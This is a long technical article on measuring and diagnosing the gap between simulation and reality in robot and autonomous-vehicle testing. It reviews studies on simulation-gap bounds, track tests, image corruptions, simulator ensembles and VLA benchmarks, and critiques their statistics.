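The theory guarantees less than these results might suggest. A run can last 200 steps, and if each independently has a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. (A single step outside the bound need not cause a crash, which may be why the robots did so well.)

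Random disturbances also tend to cancel out, but real errors may add up. If a robot pulls to the left by 1 cm at every step, it is a metre off course after 100 steps. Random sideways errors of up to 1 cm would typically leave it about 6 cm off. A controller can therefore pass in the widened simulator and still fail on a robot with a steady pull, even if every step stays within the bound. A stricter check would consider every allowed sequence of disturbances, but that takes more computation and fewer controllers would pass.

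### Bounds that vary with the state and command

A single bound has to be large enough for the worst conditions, so it is too large everywhere else. For example, a robot might follow its model closely at low speed but skid in fast turns. A *simulation-gap function* makes the bound depend on the robot's state $x$ and command $u$, so it can be small at low speed and large in fast turns.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, fit such a function in four steps:

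1. Choose a grid of states so fine that every possible state is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a grid point, and list the possible commands.
2. For each state and command, run a detailed simulator many times for one time step and average the results. Their tests with a wheeled robot used 1,000 repeats.
3. Subtract the prediction of a simple mathematical model.
4. Find the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above all these differences, including an allowance for error in the averages.

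They then add two further allowances. For each component $i$ of the state, the bound is

$$\gamma_i(x,u)=q_i^{\top}p_i(x,u)+L_i\,\epsilon+\delta_i$$

where $q_i^{\top}p_i$ is the fitted function. The term $L_i\epsilon$ covers states between the grid points, with $L_i$ limiting how fast the quantities can change from one state to the next. The term $\delta_i$ covers the remaining error from averaging a finite number of runs.

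The guarantee is that the simulator's *average* next state lies within $\gamma$ of the model's prediction, with a stated probability. It doesn't cover individual runs. If a simulated robot veered 10 cm left half the time and 10 cm right the other half, its average error would be zero. The proof also considers one state and command at a time, so the stated probability is better read as confidence in the bound at any single point than at all points at once.

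The researchers tested the wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, in the Gazebo simulator and a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator. They designed each controller to tolerate errors up to $\gamma$. Their earlier method, from *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024), assumed that the simulator always gives the same result from the same start. A TurtleBot controller designed that way crashed in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs from one starting position, while the new controller crashed in none. The stated guarantee for the new controller's average path was 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

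The link between the bound and the clean runs is less clear. The fitted TurtleBot function hardly varied with state or command, and it allowed a position error of about 11 cm along each axis at every step. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, and the modelled robot can move at most 1 cm in that time. If errors could really be that large, they could outweigh any steering, and no controller could guarantee a safe run. The 1,000 clean runs are better treated as direct evidence of how this controller performs from one starting position in Gazebo.

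These experiments all compared a mathematical model with a more detailed simulator, not with a physical robot, so the guarantee doesn't cover any difference between that simulator and reality. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) has the same limitation. It replaces the polynomial with a neural network so that nobody has to guess the right form in advance. Sangeerth and Jagtap plan to use real-world data in future, but the procedure would need to change, because even a coarse grid of 1,000 states, with the TurtleBot's 441 commands and 1,000 repeats of each state-command pair, would take 441 million real trials.

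### Conditions, time and camera images

A bound calculated from random trials holds only for the range of conditions those trials were drawn from. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) describes a TurtleBot whose controller had a guarantee of at least 98%, calculated in simulation on the assumption that random movement errors stayed below a fixed size. The real robot completed its task from all 11 starting positions, although some paths went slightly outside the predicted region. The researchers then put oil on one wheel, and the robot hit an obstacle. A bound measured on real hardware would not have covered this case unless some trials had included an oily wheel.

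Bounds can also grow quickly over a long run. Suppose the simulator adds an error of at most $b$ at each step, and the closed loop multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. The error bound $E_k$ after $k$ steps then follows

$$E_{k+1}=L\,E_k+b$$

With $b$ equal to 1 cm and $L=1$, the bound reaches a metre after 100 steps. With $L=1.05$ it reaches 26 metres, which is too large to be useful indoors. With $L=0.9$ it never exceeds 10 cm, because feedback corrects old errors faster than new ones build up. The gap between simulation and reality is harder to bound when the robot makes decisions than when it only steers. If a 1 cm difference makes a robot pass a pillar on the left instead of the right, the simulated and real paths separate at once, though both may be safe.

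Camera images are a different problem because no simple measure of the difference between two images reflects what matters for the robot's behavior. Shifting an image by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values without affecting what the robot does, while removing a distant pedestrian changes only a few but could be fatal. A team can instead compare the vision software's outputs, such as the estimated distance to an obstacle, but the errors in these outputs depend on lighting, weather and whatever else is in view.

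*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the camera and vision software with a statistical model of their errors. The model gives ranges of probabilities for what the system will do next, and the paper then checks whether the deployed system behaves consistently with those ranges. In the test, the model covered all of the system's actual trajectories. But its possible movements had a similarity of only about 0.2 to the real ones, where 1 is an exact match, so it also allowed many movements that did not occur. Verification that uses such a loose model may reject safe systems.

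### Bounding the low-level control

These limits rule out a useful bound for many complete robots, but engineers can still find useful bounds for parts of them. Low-level control, such as following a planned path or applying a commanded brake pressure, suits the method well because the relevant quantities are few and measurable, the tests are short, and feedback usually keeps errors from growing.

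In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tested a car brake on a bench in eight conditions, including wet and corroded surfaces. Their *reachset-conformant* model predicts a range of pressures and braking torques at each moment. They made this range as tight as possible while still enclosing every recording used to fit it. A range fitted to six of the tests also enclosed the other two. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) applied the same idea to two robots touching objects, where the dynamics change abruptly at contact.

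Eight brake tests are too few for a useful guarantee, as Lützow and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has $p$ fitted parameters and $n$ recorded tests, its expected coverage is at least $1-p/(n+1)$. A model with six parameters would need 119 tests to guarantee 95% expected coverage. All eight tests also used the same pressure command, so the guarantee would not extend to a driver who pumps the pedal.

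Lützow and colleagues also prove that engineers can fit models of separate components and connect them into a model that still encloses the behaviour of the whole system. The coverage guarantee is as strong as if they had fitted the same number of parameters to the whole system at once, though the predicted range is usually wider. Each component's tests must represent the conditions it will meet inside the complete system.

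For the warehouse robot, a team might show that the steering keeps it within 10 cm of its planned path on dry floors in at least 99% of runs. The planner can then leave an extra 10 cm around every pillar. This bound covers only steering error, so the team would need other evidence, such as pedestrian tests on a track, to show whether the robot will detect a person stepping out from behind a pillar.

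## Checking whether failures match

Engineers who cannot bound the gap between simulation and reality for a complete robot can still check individual failures. They find a situation in which the robot fails in simulation, recreate it physically and see whether the robot fails again. They also need to recreate some situations in which the robot succeeded in simulation, to find failures that occur only in reality.

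### A pedestrian who hesitates

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran this check with a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car used Apollo, an open-source driving system, and the simulator contained a copy of the site built from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stopping partway before walking on.

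The researchers wrote the scenario as a short program with three variables: the time between the car setting off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). Software drew values at random, simulated each combination and recorded the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. A run counted as unsafe if that distance was 2.5 metres or less. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

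About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team chose seven tests for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three were "marginal", meaning the car had passed but the settings were close to those of failed tests, and two came from a region where all the neighbouring tests were safe. On the track, a motor pulled a dummy across the road, and someone started the motor by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people spent half a day on setup and another half day on the runs.

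| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the top row, the car hit the dummy. If the simulated verdicts were unrelated to the track results, and all 23 runs were independent, agreement this strong would occur less than 1% of the time. Repeated runs of one test are not fully independent, but this is still good evidence that the simulated search found dangerous situations.

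The evidence that the passed tests were safe is weaker. In the one marginal run that turned out unsafe, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, against 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulated distance did not indicate the danger, since it was larger than the 5.45 metres recorded for one of the robustly safe tests. Only the test's similarity to failed tests marked it as risky. A team that picks track tests by simulated distance alone would have skipped it.

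Even a low failure rate among passed tests can matter, because there are so many of them. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe, and if five-eighths of those recurred on the track, the search would have found 16 real failures. If just 2% of the other 1,268 tests were also unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed 25. (The observed rate of one in 15 is probably too high for the whole set, since most of those runs used marginal tests.)

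Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment rather than the simulator. To separate the two, Fremont and colleagues simulated each track recording again five times, using the pedestrian's actual timing. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 at their worst point, in a measure that combines metres and seconds, while repeated simulations differed from one another by only 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

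### Small cars and altered images

Researchers can do many more physical runs with small vehicles. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale electric car, on an 11-metre indoor track and in a simulated copy of it. Three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, steered the car from its camera images. All three could drive 50 laps without leaving the track, so the researchers altered the images while the car was moving, using 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or fog, at five strengths. They also tried *adversarial attacks*, which add a pattern computed to push the steering in a chosen direction.

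This gave 321 pairs of simulated and real laps. Adding up the results for the three networks shows that the simulator was too lenient for some changes and too harsh for others:

| Change to the images | Pairs of laps | Passed in simulation | Passed on the real track |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
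| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial attacks | 36 | 4 | 14 |

The researchers also scored how severe each failure was, from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for a car that left the track for good in the first sector. For the corruptions, severity was the same in 165 of 285 pairs, higher in reality in 76 and higher in simulation in 44. For the attacks, it was the same in 20 of 36 pairs and higher in simulation in the other 16.

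Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can test adversarial attacks in simulation alone. The results support this if the aim is to avoid missing failures, because every attack that defeated a real car also defeated the simulated one. But 10 of the 32 simulated failures were false alarms, eight of them involving Chauffeur, which no attack defeated on the real track.

The simulated and real runs in each pair also used different policies. The researchers trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so some mismatches may come from the difference in training rather than the simulator.

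### Choosing which passed tests to repeat

In the corruption tests, 25 of the 86 laps that passed in simulation failed on the real track, a false-confidence rate of 29%. Stocco and colleagues tested whether three signals recorded in simulation could have identified those 25 laps in advance: the steering angles, the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and the network's uncertainty.

Steering did not help to select tests because its distribution was statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality. The simulated and real cars still followed different paths, so someone who compared only steering would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour transferred. Lane error did not help either.

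The network's uncertainty in simulation helped identify the laps that failed in the real world. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran each image through the network many times with different random parts switched off, and took the variance of the resulting steering angles. They then selected the laps whose uncertainty in simulation was above the median, which meant repeating 42 of the 86 laps physically. The selected laps included 21 of the 25 real failures, whereas a random choice of 42 would have included about 12.

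The paper says the method missed 5% of severe failures, but it calculates that figure by dividing the four missed failures by all 86 laps. The method actually missed 19% of the 21 severe failures. It is a good way to decide which tests to repeat first, but relying on it to skip the rest is unwise if a failure could hurt someone. The result also depends heavily on one network, DAVE-2, which had 16 of the 25 failures.

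Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, found that a simulated failure can be far more trustworthy than a simulated pass. Their small rover used a camera to follow a track marked with tape. A search algorithm placed small circles of noise in the camera images where they would most disturb the steering. They then picked 30 noise patterns that had driven the simulated rover off its track and 30 that had not, and tried each once on the real rover.

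Each pattern was run twice in simulation, and both runs were compared with the same physical result, giving 120 comparisons from 60 physical runs. Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 (95%) also failed physically. Of the 59 simulated passes, 28 (47%) failed physically. The difference between the tracks probably caused some of those 28 mismatches, because the simulated track was a large oval and the real one was a U shape with tighter turns.

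Sohail and colleagues also report a recall of 0.67, meaning that two-thirds of the physical failures had also failed in simulation. That figure depends on their choice of equal numbers of simulated passes and failures. In the typical search run, 70% of the patterns caused a simulated failure. With that mix, and the same physical failure rate for each simulated result, recall would be about 0.82. When a team chooses physical tests by their simulated result, it should report the physical failure rate separately for simulated passes and failures, because those rates don't depend on the mix.

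Practitioners seem less worried than these numbers justify. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), half of the participants had no concern about the gap between simulation and reality, and the other half only marginal concern. They recognised the simulated failures from real robots, though they still recommended checking on hardware. Recognising a failure is evidence that it is realistic, but it doesn't show whether the simulator missed others.

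A team can also make the check less work by keeping only part of the test virtual. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four set-ups on a small car: full simulation, a real car that received simulated images, a real car with virtual obstacles drawn into its camera images, and a fully real test. Drawing obstacles into real images reproduced the real car's failures best, without the need for physical obstacles.

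### Asking several simulators

Physical tests are expensive, so some researchers first check a failure in other simulators. If a car leaves the road in one simulator but not in another, a quirk of the first simulator may have caused the failure. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) presents an early version of this check, called digital siblings. The method generates roads separately in two simulators, runs each road in the other simulator, and multiplies the two failure probabilities. A road that fails 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other gets a combined score of 9%.

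Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use both simulators during the search itself. Their method, MultiSim, works in four steps:

1. Describe a road by the angles and lengths of its segments, and generate a random set of roads.
2. Run the lane-keeping system on every road in two simulators, and record how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in each.
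3. Keep and alter the roads that cause large errors in both simulators, giving preference to those where the two errors are similar and to roads unlike earlier ones.
4. Rerun a sample of the resulting failures five times in a third simulator. A failure is *valid* only if the car leaves its lane all five times.

The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems with the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. Part of the advantage over a single simulator comes from how validity was tested. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two more simulators, while one from MultiSim had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more.

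The percentages also don't show how many valid failures each search found. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as searching with the best pair of simulators. A team that can rerun every failure could therefore search in one simulator and discard the invalid failures afterwards. For TCP, a newer system, however, two of the three pairs found significantly more valid failures than most single-simulator searches.

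Results also varied widely around the average. Combining BeamNG and Donkey gave a validity rate of 99% for DAVE-2 but only about 25% for TCP. For TCP, BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%. A team with a new driving system would not know in advance which pair to use.

The main objection is that simulators can share an error. Suppose each of two simulators wrongly shows the car failing on 20% of safe roads. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 4% of those roads, but if the same flaw causes both errors, both will still be wrong on 20%. Udacity and Donkey were both built with the game engine Unity, and both treat the car as a rigid body. All three simulators may also omit the same real-world features, such as the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels. Sorokin and colleagues never tested the failures on a physical car, so "valid" in their results means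 only that a failure matched the result from a third simulator.

Requiring simulators to agree also makes it easier to miss real failures. If only one simulator models a slippery surface properly, a real skid will appear only in that simulator, and the ensemble will rank it low or discard it. Agreement is useful for deciding which failures to try first on the track, but when safety is at stake, a failure in any one simulator deserves a physical test before anyone dismisses it.

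### Failing for the same reasons

A failure found in simulation can recur on the track for a different reason. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of their unsafe track runs. In one run of a test, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. In another run of the same test, Apollo detected the dummy but kept switching between giving way and going first. Engineers who knew only that the failure had recurred would not know whether to fix the detector or the planner.

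Diagnosing every run is slow. It is simpler to check whether the same kinds of change cause the most failures in simulation and in reality. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which presents a tool for finding failures in simulated pick-and-place tasks, cites earlier work suggesting that the factors that cause failures transfer well, even when the exact thresholds do not. For example, heavier objects may cause more drops in both settings, but the drops may start at 1 kilogram in simulation and at 0.8 kilograms in reality.

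The most direct test of this idea for VLA policies is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), published in June. It compares 11,800 simulated rollouts with 1,115 real ones on nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up, turning and opening things. The five policies were π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of Nvidia's GR00T. The researchers ran them on a real arm and in three simulated benchmarks: VLA-Arena, REALM, and SIMPLER, the benchmark introduced by Li, Hsu and colleagues. They made four kinds of change to each task:

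- *Vision*: blur, contrast or different lighting.
- *Layout*: different positions for the objects.
- *Language*: differently worded instructions.
- *Behaviour*: objects that the policy had not seen before.

For each kind of change, the study ranked the five policies by success rate in simulation and in reality. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation for each benchmark, with the average MMRV in the last column:

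| Benchmark | Vision | Layout | Language | Behaviour | Average | MMRV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

REALM had the best average, but VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instructions changed. The two were equally useful for a developer who only wants the best policy, because both put π0.5 first under all four kinds of change. That was correct for three of them, but under vision changes GR00T N1.7 did best on the real arm.

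### Perturbation sensitivity

To compare weaknesses, the study defines a *perturbation sensitivity*, calculated separately for each policy in each environment (a simulator or the real world). Let $s_d$ be the policy's success rate under change $d$, and let $s_{\text{best}}$ and $s_{\text{worst}}$ be its highest and lowest success rates under any of the changes tested there. The sensitivity is

$$I_d=\frac{s_{\text{best}}-s_d}{s_{\text{best}}-s_{\text{worst}}}$$

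Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time under vision changes, 75% under language changes, 60% under layout changes and 40% with new objects. The range is 40 points, so the sensitivities are 0, 0.125, 0.5 and 1. The least damaging change always scores 0 and the most damaging always scores 1. Averaged over the five policies, the results were:

| Environment | Vision | Language | Layout | Behaviour |
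|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real arm | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | not tested |

On the real arm, unfamiliar objects did the most damage to all five policies. Their average score was 1, which is possible only if every policy scores 1. REALM ranked the four kinds of change correctly but made the policies look about twice as sensitive to wording as they were. In VLA-Arena, moving the objects did the most damage and unfamiliar objects did much less. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore have collected training data with objects in new positions, when the policies' main weakness was unfamiliar objects. SIMPLER's row is not directly comparable with the others, because the formula rescales the scores when one of the four changes is missing.

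The formula removes the size of the effect, so readers need the success rates as well. A policy with success rates of 60%, 59%, 58% and 57% would get sensitivities of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, though its success rates hardly differ and chance could easily reorder them. A sensitivity of 0 means only that the other changes did at least as much damage, so the change may still be harmful.

VLA-Arena's error may come from its choice of objects rather than its physics or images. The study used the same wording templates in every simulator and tried to match the vision and layout changes, but it kept each benchmark's own unfamiliar objects. If VLA-Arena's objects were easier to grasp than those on the real table, they would reduce performance less, even in a perfect simulator.

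REALM tested whether the choice of object affects the ranking of policies by replacing the banana in one task with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed but the order of the policies did not, and REALM concludes that the simulator's realism matters more than small differences between objects. But all six objects are long and narrow, so the test is weak evidence that the order would hold for a mug or a bag of rice.

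The study also reports that benchmarks that ranked policies better showed more realistic patterns of weakness. That is plausible, but with only three benchmarks, the two measures would give the same order by chance one time in six.

The rankings are uncertain because there were only five policies and five real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and change. A random ranking of five policies would reach a correlation of 0.7 or better about 12% of the time. Pooling the nine tasks gives 45 real rollouts for each policy under each kind of change, but the margin of error is still about ±15 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

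REALM's average MMRV of 0.03 means the policies it misordered differed by only a few points in reality. The margins of error are wide enough that the real ranking could be wrong and REALM's right. The larger mistakes, such as SIMPLER's MMRV of 0.226 for language and VLA-Arena's 0.188 for vision, are harder to attribute to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that some benchmarks mislead under particular changes than that REALM is the best of the three. The researchers say it should not be read as a definitive ranking.

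### Fine-tuning before the test

A policy may do badly in a simulator only because the images and controls are unfamiliar. The researchers therefore collected a few demonstrations of each task in REALM, fine-tuned all five policies on them and repeated the comparison with the real results:

| Measure of agreement with the real arm | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rank correlation of the policies | 0.700 | 0.875 |
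| MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Pearson correlation of the sensitivities | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Average error in the sensitivities | 0.110 | 0.041 |

After fine-tuning, the π policies scored lower in simulation on some tasks, such as stacking cubes. Agreement between simulated and real results still improved, which suggests that fine-tuning did more than raise the policies' simulated scores.

Too much fine-tuning can hide the weaknesses that the test is meant to find. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With 20, the policy ranking was still reasonable, but the sensitivities matched less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the policies overfitting to individual tasks. A policy that has memorised what to do in a scene can ignore the instruction, so rewording the instruction does no harm in simulation, even if the new wording would confuse the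 original policy on a real robot.

The rise from 0.700 to 0.875 is also smaller than it looks, because it is an average over four rankings of five policies, and five swaps of neighbouring policies in total would be enough to produce it. The sensitivity correlations are high partly because each policy's values include a 0 and a 1 by definition, so half of the values match automatically once the simulator's most and least damaging changes are correct.

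As with PolaRiS, the simulated score after fine-tuning measures a modified policy. Here the demonstrations also came from the test tasks, which makes memorisation more likely. The paper does not specify whether the real arm ran the original policies or the fine-tuned ones. If it ran the originals, the simulated and real tests used different policies, and the improvement shows only that the modified policies are a useful stand-in for the originals.

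The researchers also used the same real results to choose the best number of demonstrations and to judge the method, so the agreement may be inflated, as with the tuned Habitat settings. A team that copies the approach should run the policies without fine-tuning as well, since a weakness that disappears after 20 demonstrations in the simulator may remain on the robot.

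## Finding which part of the simulation causes the mismatch

*Physical AI* uses a hypothetical case to show how engineers can trace a mismatch to its cause. A company's robots open drawers in office kitchens. At one site, they approach and grip the handle correctly but keep stalling when they pull. The engineers rebuild that kitchen in simulation from a scan and the robots' logs. The simulated robot approaches and grips as the real ones did but opens the drawer easily, so the fault is more likely to lie in the simulated drawer than in the camera or the grasp. The engineers then pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find two mechanisms that the simulated drawer lacks. A soft-close damper resists movement, and a detent (a catch) holds the drawer until the pull is strong enough.

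The cause determines which other simulated results the engineers should doubt. A missing detent affects every test with a similar drawer, but not tests of wiping a table. If the cause were instead a delay in the arm's motors, the table tests would be suspect too.

### Five possible sources

*Physical AI* sorts the causes into four groups: dynamics, observation, the range of conditions covered and the definition of success. The table below adapts its diagnostic table but gives action and timing a separate row because they need their own test.

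| Source | Typical symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Overshooting, unexpected slipping or jamming, objects that bend wrongly | Send the same commands to the real and simulated robots and compare the movements | Measure the physical values or add the missing mechanism |
| Observation | A sensible movement in the wrong place, or failures in particular light or on particular materials | Compare sensor data for matched scenes | Calibrate the sensors and model their noise |
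| Action and timing | Jerky, late or unstable movement, especially at speed | Compare commanded with executed actions and measure the delay from camera to motor | Match the delays, filters and control rates |
| Range of conditions | Failures concentrated on certain objects, layouts or starting positions | Split the results by condition | Simulate the missing conditions |
| Success criterion | The simulator counts successes that a person would reject | Score recordings by hand | Redefine success and rescore |

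The same symptom can have different causes. For example, an arm may overshoot because the simulator has the wrong friction value or because the real motor receives its commands late. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real robots often have filters and rate limits in closed firmware, so even the engineers may not know what happens to a command before it reaches the motor. Real robots may also have safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that the simulation lacks.

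Some causes are much easier to fix than others, so it makes sense to rule out the easy ones first. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, notes that accurate modelling can often remove errors in joint limits, coordinate frames and controller frequency. Friction, deformation and backlash (play in the gears) are harder to reproduce.

Robotics papers often list possible causes of a mismatch. *Fail2Progress* (2025), for example, lists noisier perception, differences in control, inaccurate object shapes and inaccurate physics. Such a list is a good starting point, but showing which cause made a particular run fail requires a test.

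### A diagnostic sequence

The easiest check is to watch recordings of the simulated and real runs and score both by hand against the same written criterion. The robot's behaviour stays the same, so any change in the mismatch comes from the scoring. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not stay in a real fixture. A simulator can also end a run based on exact collision data that no real sensor provides.

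The engineers should then split the results by object, layout and lighting. If the real robot fails only on glossy handles, and the simulation contained none, the simulator may be accurate for everything it does contain, in which case the mismatch comes from a gap in the test set.

If the mismatch remains, engineers next replay a real run in simulation. They place the simulated robot in the recorded starting position, send it the commands from the real run and compare its movement with the real robot's. The replay doesn't use the policy or the camera, so a difference must come from the dynamics or from changes to the commands before they reach the motors. Engineers can separate these two causes if they recorded both the actions the policy chose and the commands the motors received. If replaying the motor commands reproduces the real movement but replaying the policy's actions does not, something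 between the policy and the motors is altering the actions.

Replaying a motion at two speeds helps distinguish a delay from a calibration error. For a hand moving at half a metre per second, a 50-millisecond delay causes a position error of 2.5 cm, and at half that speed the error is 1.25 cm. A fixed calibration error is the same at both speeds.

Long replays can be misleading because contact magnifies small differences. A block that a gripper touches two millimetres off-centre may spin away instead of sliding. The engineers can limit this effect by resetting the simulation to the recorded state every half second or so. They should also repeat the replay on the real robot to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

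To test whether the observations contribute to the mismatch, engineers can run the policy offline on recorded camera images and on simulated images of the same scenes, then compare its outputs. The system does not act on these outputs, so the dynamics cannot affect the result. If the outputs differ more between real and simulated images than between two real images of the same scene, the images are at least part of the cause. A policy that remembers earlier images needs the whole sequence, not single frames.

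The images may still cause the mismatch even if the outputs are similar on every frame, because in this open-loop test the outputs do not affect later frames. *Physical AI* cites a theoretical result that if a policy trained by imitation errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in familiar states, its performance loss over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow. The visible failure may therefore come long after its cause, so engineers should look for the first moment when the simulated and real runs diverge.

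The last step is to replace one simulated component at a time and repeat the closed-loop test. The engineers might add the measured delay, then restore the original timing and use the measured friction instead. The component whose replacement brings the simulated results closest to the real ones is the most likely cause of the mismatch. In the study that simulated a rope and a plush sloth, leaving out the colour correction greatly weakened the SRCC for pushing a block, so appearance mattered for that task.

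*Physical AI* reports that in another study of pushing tasks, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that narrowing the physics gap mattered more than making images realistic. But they were studying what makes simulated data useful for training, while the colour correction affected how well a simulator ranked finished policies. The main cause of the mismatch can differ between those two uses, even for similar tasks, so a team can't rely on the literature to identify it.

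### When causes interact

Replacing one component at a time works well only if the causes act separately. Take an invented robot that catches objects from a conveyor belt. It succeeds 60% of the time in reality, and its simulator has no delay and too much friction:

| Delay | Friction | Simulated success |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Too high | 95% |
| Measured | Too high | 93% |
| None | Measured | 92% |
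| Measured | Measured | 60% |

Correcting the grip timing and the friction separately lowers the success rate by only two and three points. The other 30 of the 35 points come from the two effects combined, not from another cause. The robot usually holds the object when only one of these problems occurs, but drops it when the grip is late and the object is slippery.

In the fully corrected simulator, by contrast, removing the delay raises success by 32 points and restoring the high friction raises it by 33, so each appears to explain almost the whole gap. Engineers should therefore test each correction both alone and with all the others in place. If the two results differ greatly, the causes interact.

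Errors can also cancel each other. The robot that holds a box between its palms has a weight limit of $2\mu F$. If the real friction coefficient is 0.4 and the real force is 60 newtons, while the simulation uses 0.6 and 40 newtons, the limit is 48 newtons in both. Correcting only the friction lowers the simulated limit to 32 newtons, so the simulated robot drops 40-newton boxes that the real one can hold. Agreement gets worse, and a team that keeps only changes that improve agreement would undo the correction.

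Testing every combination of five corrections takes 32 versions of the simulator, or 6,400 runs at 200 runs per version. This is practical in a fast simulator. If the simulator is too slow for that, engineers can concentrate on components that act on the same event, such as friction and grip force.

### Corrections that fit for the wrong reason

A correction that makes the simulation match one set of real runs may still be wrong. *Physical AI* distinguishes parameter errors, such as a wrong friction value, from structural errors, such as a missing mechanism. Calibration can fix only the parameter errors.

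In the drawer example, suppose the detent releases at 30 newtons and the drawer then takes 8 newtons to slide. Engineers who don't know about the detent might raise the simulated friction to 30 newtons along the whole track. The simulated robot would then stall like the real one. But if the robot freed the drawer with a sharp tug and then pulled gently, the simulation would wrongly predict that it would stall again a centimetre later.

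Even when the model contains every mechanism, different parameter values can fit the same data. If an arm accelerates 10% too slowly, its motor may be 10% weaker than the simulated one, or its load may be 11% heavier. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so both explanations fit equally well. Adding a known weight equal to the simulated load distinguishes them, because an arm with the weaker motor would then accelerate about 5% more slowly than one with the heavier load. *Physical AI* recommends running such tests at speeds, loads and contact points outside the data used for fitting. It also recommends choosing movements that depend on the suspected mechanism, since a grasp that never slips provides little information about friction.

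For the drawer, the engineers would fit the simulated damper and detent to data from the site where the robots stalled, then test the updated simulation against other drawers at that site and elsewhere.

### Comparing what happens inside the policy

These tests take time, so researchers have looked for quicker signs of a mismatch in the images or in the policy's internal responses to them. These comparisons often produce attractive heatmaps, but a tester needs to know whether anyone has checked the results against real performance.

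*A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (Park, Pahk and colleagues, 2023) compared attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most strongly activate a network. It took the maps from a network that detects lane markings and reduced each one to a histogram of how many pixels received each level of attention. In the last layer examined, two sets of real road images had a similarity of 0.989. Simulated images scored 0.882 against real ones, or 0.972 after another network made them look more realistic. Random noise scored 0.496.

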